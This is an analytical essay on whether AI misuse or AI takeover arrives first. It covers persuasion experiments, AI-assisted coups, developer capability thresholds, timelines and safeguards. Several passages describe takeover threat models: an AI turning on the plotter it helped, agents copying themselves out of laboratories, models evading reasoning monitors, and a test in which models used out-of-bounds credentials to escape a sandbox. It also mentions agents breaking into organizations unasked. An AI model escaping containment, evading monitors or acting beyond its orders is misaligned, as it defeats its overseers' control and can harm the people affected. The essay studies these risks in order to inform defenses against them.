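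Conquering other countries would require more capabilities. One objection to Amodei is that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-equipped aggressor. He replies that powerful AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. These are all additional capabilities, and they would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because one surviving submarine could destroy the aggressor's cities. Amodei also suggests that surveillance and propaganda might be enough, without ever creating a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. That would take fewer weapons but far greater persuasive ability.

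A tyranny also has to last to be comparable with an AI takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power alone doesn't establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. One also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. One of those ways is the death of a human ruler, whose successors may disagree about what to do next.

### Weapons that need one skill and weapons that need many

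Misuse for destruction also varies in what it asks of AI. Martin's 2024 survey for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, covers eight weapons technologies that AI could improve and sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Near term | Biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| Intermediate | Autonomous drones, automated strategic command and control, faster weapons research |
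| Long term | Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons, orbital weapons |

Martin asks nine questions about each technology, including whether the necessary intellectual ability will come soon, whether the weapon depends on physical hardware, and whether machines could automate its production. Hacking faces few of these obstacles because it is almost entirely software. Biological weapons need equipment, but much of it already exists, and Martin cites an estimate that about 30,000 people have access to it. Radically better nuclear weapons would be much harder to produce, since somebody has to build them and the materials are easier to monitor. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* also lists automated weapons factories among the longer-term concerns.

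In automated command and control, AI systems help direct a country's strategic forces. Martin thinks this might be technically easy after certain advances but bureaucratically difficult, because a government has to agree to it. A terrorist therefore couldn't bring it about just by getting a more capable chatbot.

Another of the nine questions is whether a capability will arrive before general *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful and broad enough to transform society. Martin thinks narrow systems could probably do a lot of hacking without understanding the world outside computer networks, though more general ability might be necessary against well-defended targets. For biological weapons, specialized systems trained on the right data could help, but general ability might be useful for the laboratory work. If a weapon requires general transformative AI, it can't arrive before that AI does.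 Such AI might also be able to take over, so misuse of the weapon might not become possible much earlier than takeover.

Martin's tiers are rough judgments from 2024, with "near term" meaning about five years. Developments in hacking since then have fitted the first tier well. The lower tiers are more speculative, but they show that "misuse" ranges from a stolen password to an orbital weapon, and only some of these need few AI capabilities.

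### Can one person rule the world with a narrow system?

In the altered paperclip story, a man gains world power using a system that is superb at production but poor at strategy. In Martin's closest scenario, a company secretly develops a superintelligent AI that obeys its leaders. The company buys stakes in key industries, steers public opinion, places advisers inside governments and uses drones to disable the few countries that resist. Martin's initial intuition puts the scenario's plausibility at 3 out of 10, partly because the conspirators might struggle to attract talent or keep the secret. Unlike the man's narrow production system, this AI is extremely general.

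The man's plan could fail because factories don't make people obey. Carlsmith observes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. A man with a highly productive system could buy a lot of cooperation, but anyone he hired could refuse an order, talk to a journalist or try to replace him. To do without these people, he would need machines that could do their jobs.

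Those machines could be separate programs instead of one general system, one to fly drones, another to sort intercepted calls and another to write propaganda. None of them would need goals of its own or any understanding of power, but together they would need many capabilities. And since one person can closely supervise only a few machines at a time, an army of a million drones would have to make nearly all its own decisions.

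The argument is stronger for an intelligence agency, which already has thousands of staff, a budget and legal authority. AI could make the agency much more powerful by adding only hacking or analysis. But the agency would still depend on its staff, some of whom might refuse to act against their own country. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He notes that democracies normally have safeguards against using their armies and spies at home, but that tools needing so few operators might bypass them.

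### Paying and deceiving people

An AI without a body might get people to do its physical work. Amodei considers the lack of a body the best counterargument to the idea that AI could take over the world, but he isn't convinced by it. An AI could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research. People already do a lot of work for employers and customers they have never met.

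The simplest way for an AI to get human help is to pay for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Carlsmith quotes, describes an AI smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and "pay a human to put together the ingredients for a nanosystem". Hiring someone spares this AI the assembly, but it must still design a working molecular machine, a harder task that no one alive can do.

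Paying people also requires money and a way to send it. This was an obstacle for the agent that repeatedly failed to pay for a phone number in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A more capable system could earn or steal money, or it might have a company account to spend from.

Few people would knowingly help an AI escape human control, even for good pay, so a power-seeking AI would probably have to hide what the work was for. This could be easy for ordinary jobs. A technician who installs servers for a company she has never heard of has no reason to ask who will use them. It gets harder when the job looks strange, or when people who were told different stories meet. The maintainer who refused suspicious code from an agent with several false identities was able to do so because he could examine the code.

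### How persuasive is AI?

An AI that can't buy or deceive people could try to win them over. The best evidence on how well it can do this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The paper describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, held between October 2025 and May 2026.

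In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or with a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. The text conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

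The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had 21 days' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The ordinary people could earn only a £10 bonus, but the top performers in the other groups could win up to £1,000.

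| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their one-point improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

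The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could say. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached ones. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable factual claims at full speed and about 12 under these limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the claims were false. This would help an AI that wanted to deceive people.

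In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had an unrelated chat, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. People who had heard the appeal for Save the Children received a second £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

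This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people better than skilled strangers can in one short written conversation, and persuasion is one of the seven capabilities on the loss-of-control list. But it is weak evidence that AI can recruit accomplices. The participants had signed up for paid research, and the most anyone asked of them was to give a popular charity £1 that the researchers had just handed them. An accomplice might have to break the law, risk prison and keep helping in secret for months. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to spoken conversation, higher stakes or people who would never opt into such a chat, and that a trusted friend might be harder to beat than a stranger.

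A recruiter doesn't have to persuade the average person, however. Suppose an AI contacts 100,000 people, and one in 5,000 agrees to help while one in 1,000 reports it to the police. It gets 20 accomplices, but also 100 police reports. A human who could talk to only 50 people would probably get neither. So holding a huge number of conversations gives the AI more chances to succeed but also makes it much easier to detect, unless it can choose its targets well or hide what it is recruiting them for.

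The study also bears on Amodei's worry about propaganda. He thinks much more powerful models that got to know people over months or years could essentially brainwash many or most of them. One conversation doesn't do this, since its effect mostly fades. But nobody in these experiments had hundreds of conversations with the same AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers should test whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect.

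### Allying with someone who wants power

A power-seeking AI's most useful human ally might be a person who wants power for himself. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing a report on how small groups could seize power with AI, argues that coups and AI takeovers have quite similar threat models, and that coups are comparably important but much more neglected. The report focuses on single countries, but the post suggests that similar dynamics could let someone take over the world.

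Someone who replaces disloyal people with machines needs the machines to be loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines a dictator whose drones and robots follow orders with total loyalty and put down every uprising. Loyalty is a disposition, and developers don't yet know how to guarantee it. A hacker can put up with an unreliable AI because he can check whether a password works, but a dictator can't safely test his army's loyalty by waiting to see if it turns on him.

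According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to keep the power it had helped seize. The plotter would supply the AI with money, access, political cover and a reason to disarm everyone else. On its own account, the AI would need to do little more than follow the plotter's orders until the coup succeeded and then stop obeying. This would take much less independent effort than a standard takeover, though the AI would still need the abilities to make the coup work.

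The plotter's own caution may limit the danger. He has good reason to test the system and to keep some human guards and a way to switch it off. But each precaution leaves him dependent on people who might betray him, which is the problem he wanted AI to solve.

### When people have already handed over control

An AI system also needs fewer capabilities if its job already gives it what it would otherwise have to take. Of the ten functions of a takeover described earlier, nine required some capability. If institutions have given an AI access to critical systems, a budget and machines to run, three of the nine need no skill beyond the AI's ordinary job. It would still need capabilities for the other six, such as hiding its intentions and defeating any resistance. It could also survive shutdown attempts more easily, since people may hesitate to turn off a system that runs their hospitals.

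Institutions could have strong reasons to hand over this much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and that refusing them may look irresponsible. As the systems take on more, operations become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. Kempkey and colleagues expect something similar in smaller wars, where decision-makers might become more willing to grant risky permissions. They think this could give a misaligned system more information about its situation, more power to act, and more freedom to pursue hidden aims.

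Automation also makes hacking more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an AI-run military might give the attacker control of it, not just disable it. A criminal, a foreign state or an AI could then acquire an army with a single capability. Similarly, Martin judges that cyberattacks probably can't do more damage than a nuclear war unless the world is very heavily automated or the attacker gets into automated command systems.

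AIs may be able to take over even if no single AI could do it alone, since Carlsmith thinks many agents could disempower everyone without cooperating. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and starts copying itself, and another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, humans could lose control even if the AIs fight one another and none of them plans to rule the world.

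Carlsmith thinks it would be hard to avoid depending on AI in this way. Defending a network against a superhuman AI hacker may take a superhuman AI defender, and supervising an AI that people can't understand may take another AI. Power then depends increasingly on these systems. He sees several ways to reduce the danger, including relying on tools that aren't agents, improving defensive technology and cutting off channels AIs could use to coordinate.

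The chance of a takeover would depend heavily on how alike the AI systems are, even if their capabilities stayed the same. Suppose 100 AI systems run a country's essential services, a takeover requires 60 of them to stop obeying people in the same week, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so. A takeover is practically impossible if the systems behave independently, but its chance is 5 percent if they are copies of one model that all respond to the same event in the same way.

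These are predictions about institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and governments could choose otherwise. Kempkey and colleagues note that requirements for human involvement could preserve people's power to override AI, and that AI might also strengthen institutions by improving records and coordination and reducing corruption. They think the outcome depends on whether AI mainly assists human overseers or replaces them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes that countries insist on human control over their adversaries' weapons as well as their own. It argues that the world has avoided nuclear war partly because people remained in control, and raises the question of whether military AI could leave room for the human disobedience that avoiding war sometimes required.

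### The version of the claim that survives

An AI with a willing human partner never has to do more than an AI working alone to cause the same harm by the same route. The original claim is right to that extent, but the size of the advantage varies widely. It is largest when one person can start a harm that then spreads or repeats without anyone's cooperation, especially if that person already has most of the necessary skills. It shrinks when the harm consists of ruling people, because the AI then has to replace everyone who might refuse. In that case, the human partner may contribute little besides the goal and whatever authority he started with.

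Misuse does not always need fewer AI capabilities than takeover. A state that wants a weapon nobody has ever designed may need more advanced AI than a takeover would if AI systems already ran an army and only had to stop taking orders.

In a country with a fully automated army, misuse and takeover may require almost the same capabilities. A president could order the army to attack his own people, or the army could ignore his orders and attack everyone, including him. Either attack would use the same drones and software, so the outcome would depend on who had the authority to command them and whether they obeyed.

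## Which danger is arriving first?

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a United States Senate subcommittee that the dangers of AI fell into three periods (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said that problems such as bias and loss of privacy had already begun. Within two to three years, AI systems might become so good at science and engineering that people could misuse them for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". He placed the danger of autonomous systems escaping human control last and gave no date for it.

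The biology forecast came from a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that nobody can learn from Google or a textbook. The systems of the time could supply some of them, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, without guardrails, there was a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing steps within two to three years.

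### How the 2023 forecast has held up

The forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay that, near the start of that period, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. Results from the Active Site laboratory trial, run in the same months, suggested a smaller gain but didn't rule out a doubling. Amodei also wrote in the essay that models were "approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish. In September 2026, just after the period ended, Anthropic judged that its best model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon.

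The forecast was about right on knowledge, if the measurements by the forecaster's own company are reliable. There is much less evidence that AI has supplied every missing piece, which is what he warned about.

He was also right that people would misuse AI for hacking, though he ranked it behind biology as a danger, and hacking is where the harm has happened. His order looks less accurate for autonomous systems. In 2023 he described most AI systems as "passive", but in April 2026, within the period he had set for misuse, Claude was breaking into real organizations that nobody had asked it to attack. Those break-ins were small, and nothing like the threat to humanity that he put at the far end of his long-term risks.

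Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. That doesn't refute the forecast, which was about what AI would make possible without guardrails, because Anthropic and some other companies added them. This condition makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The forecast is also easy to misremember. Senator Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying that several witnesses had put the timeline at two years "before we see some of the biological, most severe dangers" (official record, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Amodei had said when AI might be able to help with an attack, not when people would see one.

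### The thresholds that developers have declared

Capability thresholds give a more regular record. OpenAI rates its models in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and its two main levels are High and Critical. The levels concern "severe harm", which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a far higher bar than the one in California's Senate Bill 53.

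A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI set out both hacking conditions before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

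Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

| Date | Model | What the developer declared |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Needs stronger protections against help with biological weapons |
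| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High in biology, as a precaution |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | High in biology and hacking, below High in self-improvement |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | OpenAI can't rule out Critical in hacking |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in hacking |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 but not CB-2; low risk from automated AI research |
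| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | High in biology, Critical in hacking |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Neither CB-2 nor the AI research threshold |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in biology, Critical in hacking, High in self-improvement |

OpenAI's ratings rose in roughly the order the misuse-first view predicts. Help for novices in biology came first, then highly autonomous hacking. The High rating for self-improvement came 16 months after the first High rating in biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model with that self-improvement rating that OpenAI has released to outside users. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the rating means that a model can speed up the development of later AI systems, for example by proposing its own improvements to code and training, though people still have to supervise it.

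Neither company has a threshold called "takeover". The closest is automated AI research, because an AI that improves AI could quickly produce the remaining capabilities. Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misaligned behavior. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised that rating from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by the year's hacking incidents.

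The Critical level for hacking is relevant to both misuse and takeover, because a model that needs "only a high level desired goal" would have the same skill if the goal came from its training rather than a person.

### What does a declared threshold prove?

Declaring a threshold shows that a company has enough doubt to pay for safeguards. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

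The declaration that a model has crossed a threshold is weaker evidence that the danger exists, or that it began on that date. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A company that takes such precautions will sometimes declare a threshold crossed too early.

The scores also depend on how a company counts refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biologists, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and so the same underlying knowledge, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on one test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Rosalind refused 9.4 percent of the questions and got 78.3 percent right, while Astra refused 29.2 percent and got 63.3 percent right. OpenAI then counts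 every refusal as a correct answer to estimate what safety training may be hiding. This raises Rosalind's score to 85.0 percent, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80 percent for High. After the adjustment, Rosalind passes the threshold on three of four tests. OpenAI says that these tests aren't a full measure of a model's capacity for biological harm.

The same caution applies to a threshold that a company has not declared. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 for CB-2 by having experts use it on hard research problems, including ones on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 phage participants, 13 said they couldn't have done the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus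 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

Zvi agrees that this falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what number would have been high enough. Similarly, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as saying it has no threshold yet for a worrying result on a test GPT-6.2 Astra took, in which a model runs weeks of simulated laboratory work by itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for both new biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research.

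Even so, several independent judgments suggest that AI is still weak at devising new weapons. Turner reports that two leading pandemic scientists who tried to get dangerous ideas out of GPT-6.2 Astra told OpenAI that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological capability. AI currently seems better at bringing a person up to an existing standard than at exceeding the best experts, so it will probably help novices make known weapons before it helps states design new ones.

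The dispute over automated AI research is less settled. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached its threshold. Zvi thinks Anthropic can't say so with confidence days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by about 1.9 times. METR's estimate makes Anthropic's judgment look like a close call, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 has reached the threshold, because it had a wide range and concerned a somewhat stronger internal model.

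### Three views of the order

The case that misuse is arriving first rests on this record. Developers have declared that their models could give dangerous help with biology and hacking, and criminals and spies have already used AI agents to break into companies. No developer has declared that a model could take over. The case is strongest for hacking, where the harm has already happened. For biology, it depends on the developers' judgments, because the laboratory evidence for novices is weak and old.

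Others accept this order and think that takeover deserves more attention anyway. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, gives reasons to expect the danger to grow steeply. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes three mechanisms:

- More capable systems can do more reasoning that people can't read, so they are more likely to be deceiving their developers without anyone noticing or training it out.
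- Companies will use them more, give them more access and check their work less, because that is productive.
- They are better at sabotage, at escaping control and finally at the takeover itself, which is very hard even after an escape.

Because the three mechanisms work at the same time, the risk can rise much faster than any one of them. Redwood Research roughly estimates the risk from a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. If its AI systems triple the speed of AI research, the risk is equivalent to about a 0.25 percent chance of takeover. At a tenfold speed-up it is twenty times higher, about 5 percent, and when AI can just about do the research without people it is 25 percent. Redwood calls these guesses very uncertain. If METR's figure of 1.9 measures roughly the same thing, Anthropic is still below the lowest speed-up in these estimates, but not by much.

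Whether a later danger deserves priority also depends on its size. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone uses AI to kill 5 million people in the next decade, which amounts to 1 million expected deaths. Suppose also that a takeover would have a 50 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. Takeover would then account for more expected deaths if its probability were above about 1 in 4,000. The threshold would be lower for someone who also cares about the loss of humanity's future.

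Such sums are weak because they depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Amodei thinks that people who argue from first principles that takeover is inevitable, or even probable, mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says the models his company builds have a wide range of humanlike motivations rather than the single goal the argument assumes. But he accepts a weaker version, in which AI systems behave unpredictably, some of their strange behavior will be coherent and persistent, and some of that could be destructive. He sees takeover as a real risk but not the default outcome, which justifies preparing for it but not neglecting misuse.

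On a third view, AI is moving so fast that the order hardly matters. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that if trends continue, AI systems capable of "overthrowing governments" might arrive within a year, though they might not. The gap between misuse and autonomy has also shrunk in Amodei's forecasts. In 2023 he expected misuse in two to three years and autonomy after that. In the 2026 essay he says that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and running as millions of copies, could be one to two years away, though it could also take much longer. He thinks these AIs would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if they "chose to".

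If they are right, safeguards against misuse will have barely started working by the time takeover is possible. The new American rules on synthetic DNA take full effect in October 2027, eleven months after Zvi's post. But neither writer gives a probability for the short timeline, and the evidence that AI improves more slowly on messy real work than on benchmarks makes it less likely. The order would also still matter if the gap were only a year, because a criminal could use a new hacking model in that time, though a novice might not be able to learn laboratory work.

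### Capability, access and the event

People disagree about which danger is arriving first largely because they date a danger's arrival from different events. A capability can exist in a laboratory long before anyone with bad intentions can use it, and that person may then take years to act or never act.

Since 2026 the companies have limited who can use some of their models' capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public can still use only Fable, which has safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers it. OpenAI likewise gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organizations that can show a legitimate purpose.

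This separation can be short-lived. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* says that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale with hacking capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to approved security teams two weeks earlier. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, but the refusals and monitoring that limit public use can fail. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and fixed only part of the problem. SecureBio found that an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

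Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the results of repeatedly testing models from ten developers on the same 542 biology prompts. Between early October and early November, most results stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent. That change helped honest users, but a company could loosen a filter on dangerous questions just as quietly. Amodei worries that companies may drop their filters to save money, since nothing requires them to keep the filters.

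When people get access to AI without any safeguards probably depends most on open-weight models, because the developer can't take a model back once people have downloaded it. In 2023 Amodei named open-weight models as one of three ways around a careful company's safeguards, along with stealing a model and building one from scratch.

If the 6-to-10-month lag the UK AI Security Institute measured in 2025 also held in biology, open-weight models would have caught up between January and May 2026 with the first systems OpenAI rated High. They would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between March and July 2027. Both ranges are extrapolations, and the lag may differ between fields and was already shrinking by July 2026. But they suggest that restricting access to the best models delays the spread of their capabilities by only several months, so work on any safeguard that takes longer to build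 has to start before the capability appears.

| | Capability | Unprotected access | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice makes a known biological weapon** | Possible since mid-2025 on precautionary ratings; declared by Anthropic in 2026 | Perhaps already, through open-weight models | None known |
| **Expert-level hacking without supervision** | Declared by OpenAI in September 2026 | Perhaps in 2027 | Break-ins since 2025, with weaker models |
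| **Takeover** | Not declared by anyone | Not needed | None; small unordered break-ins since April 2026 |

A misaligned AI could act from inside the company that trained it, so takeover doesn't require anyone to have unprotected access to the model. Takeover could therefore happen before a biological attack even if the capability for the attack came first. If an open-weight model gives novices enough help in mid-2027 and an attack takes a year of work, the earliest attack would come in mid-2028. Under the short timelines, AI capable of takeover would arrive before then.

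A biological attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out, so Amodei expects some delay even after such an attack becomes widely possible.

### What the order means for safeguards

Which safeguards to start first depends on how long each takes to build, as well as on when each danger arrives. Suppose AI will let novices make a biological weapon in two years, and the safeguards against that take one year to put in place. Suppose also that takeover becomes possible in four years, and a reliable way to check a model's goals takes six years to develop. Work on the weapon safeguards could then wait a year, but work on checking goals would already be two years late, even though takeover is the later danger.

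Much of the new effort goes to biology. In November 2026, Hindustan Times reported on Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND recommends several layers of defense because no single one is reliable, including restricted access to models, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Sella Nevo of RAND says "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". That is a good reason for the spending even if an attack is unlikely. Amodei argues that prevention matters more in biology than in hacking because a pathogen spreads by itself, while vaccines and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people. He has some hope that defenders can keep up in hacking.

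Amodei also argued in his testimony for starting with misuse. He said long-term risks are too abstract for lawmakers to handle directly, so it may be best to approach them through more imminent ones "that serve as practice for them". This is partly right, because some safeguards help against both dangers. Keeping thieves from stealing a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. Outside testers, incident reports and monitoring can help with both too, and he suggested in 2023 that the same testing regime could check whether autonomous systems can escape control.

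We can learn little about takeover from other safeguards. DNA screening doesn't stop an AI that seeks power through money and hacking. A filter that reads users' requests won't catch an agent whose user asked for something harmless. That case calls for monitoring what the agent writes and does as it works. But in the card that Zvi quotes, OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

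### Would an early disaster be a warning?

If misuse comes first, a terrible attack might frighten governments into preparing for takeover. Amodei thinks much stronger action may become justified, but that it needs stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than exists today and enough detail about the danger to write rules that address it. An AI-assisted epidemic would supply the evidence, but the detail would be about pathogens, DNA suppliers and chatbot users rather than takeover.

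A terrorist attack that used AI would be little evidence of whether AI systems will resist human control. Terrorists are about as likely to misuse AI whether or not AI systems are hard to control, so a minister who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will resist has no reason to change her estimate after an attack. Suppose instead that AI agents break into a company without orders, and that this is three times as likely if AI systems are hard to control. Her estimate should then rise to 25 percent, even if the break-in hurt nobody.

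A disaster could change her other beliefs, such as how powerful AI is and how far to trust companies' safeguards. Her government might then create inspectorates and emergency powers that it would also need to deal with an AI takeover. Or it might demand AI that obeys its owners without question, restrict AI to a few trusted groups, and automate its defenses. Those measures could prevent another attack, but they could also give some AI systems more of the access they would need for a takeover.

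Redwood Research expects the case for worrying about misalignment to get easier to make before the risk becomes huge, because AI systems will by then be obviously powerful and useful. That is plausible, and the 2026 break-ins did change Anthropic's own rating. But the expectation depends on people continuing to notice failures while they are still small.

Anthropic recently tested whether its models would break out of a deliberately weakened test environment. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios couldn't be solved any other way. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2's output also included suspicion that it was being tested more often than the output of any other recent Claude model did. The drop may mean that the training worked, or that the model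 has become better at recognizing a test. In the second case, the failures that would warn people about takeover could be disappearing from tests before they disappear elsewhere.
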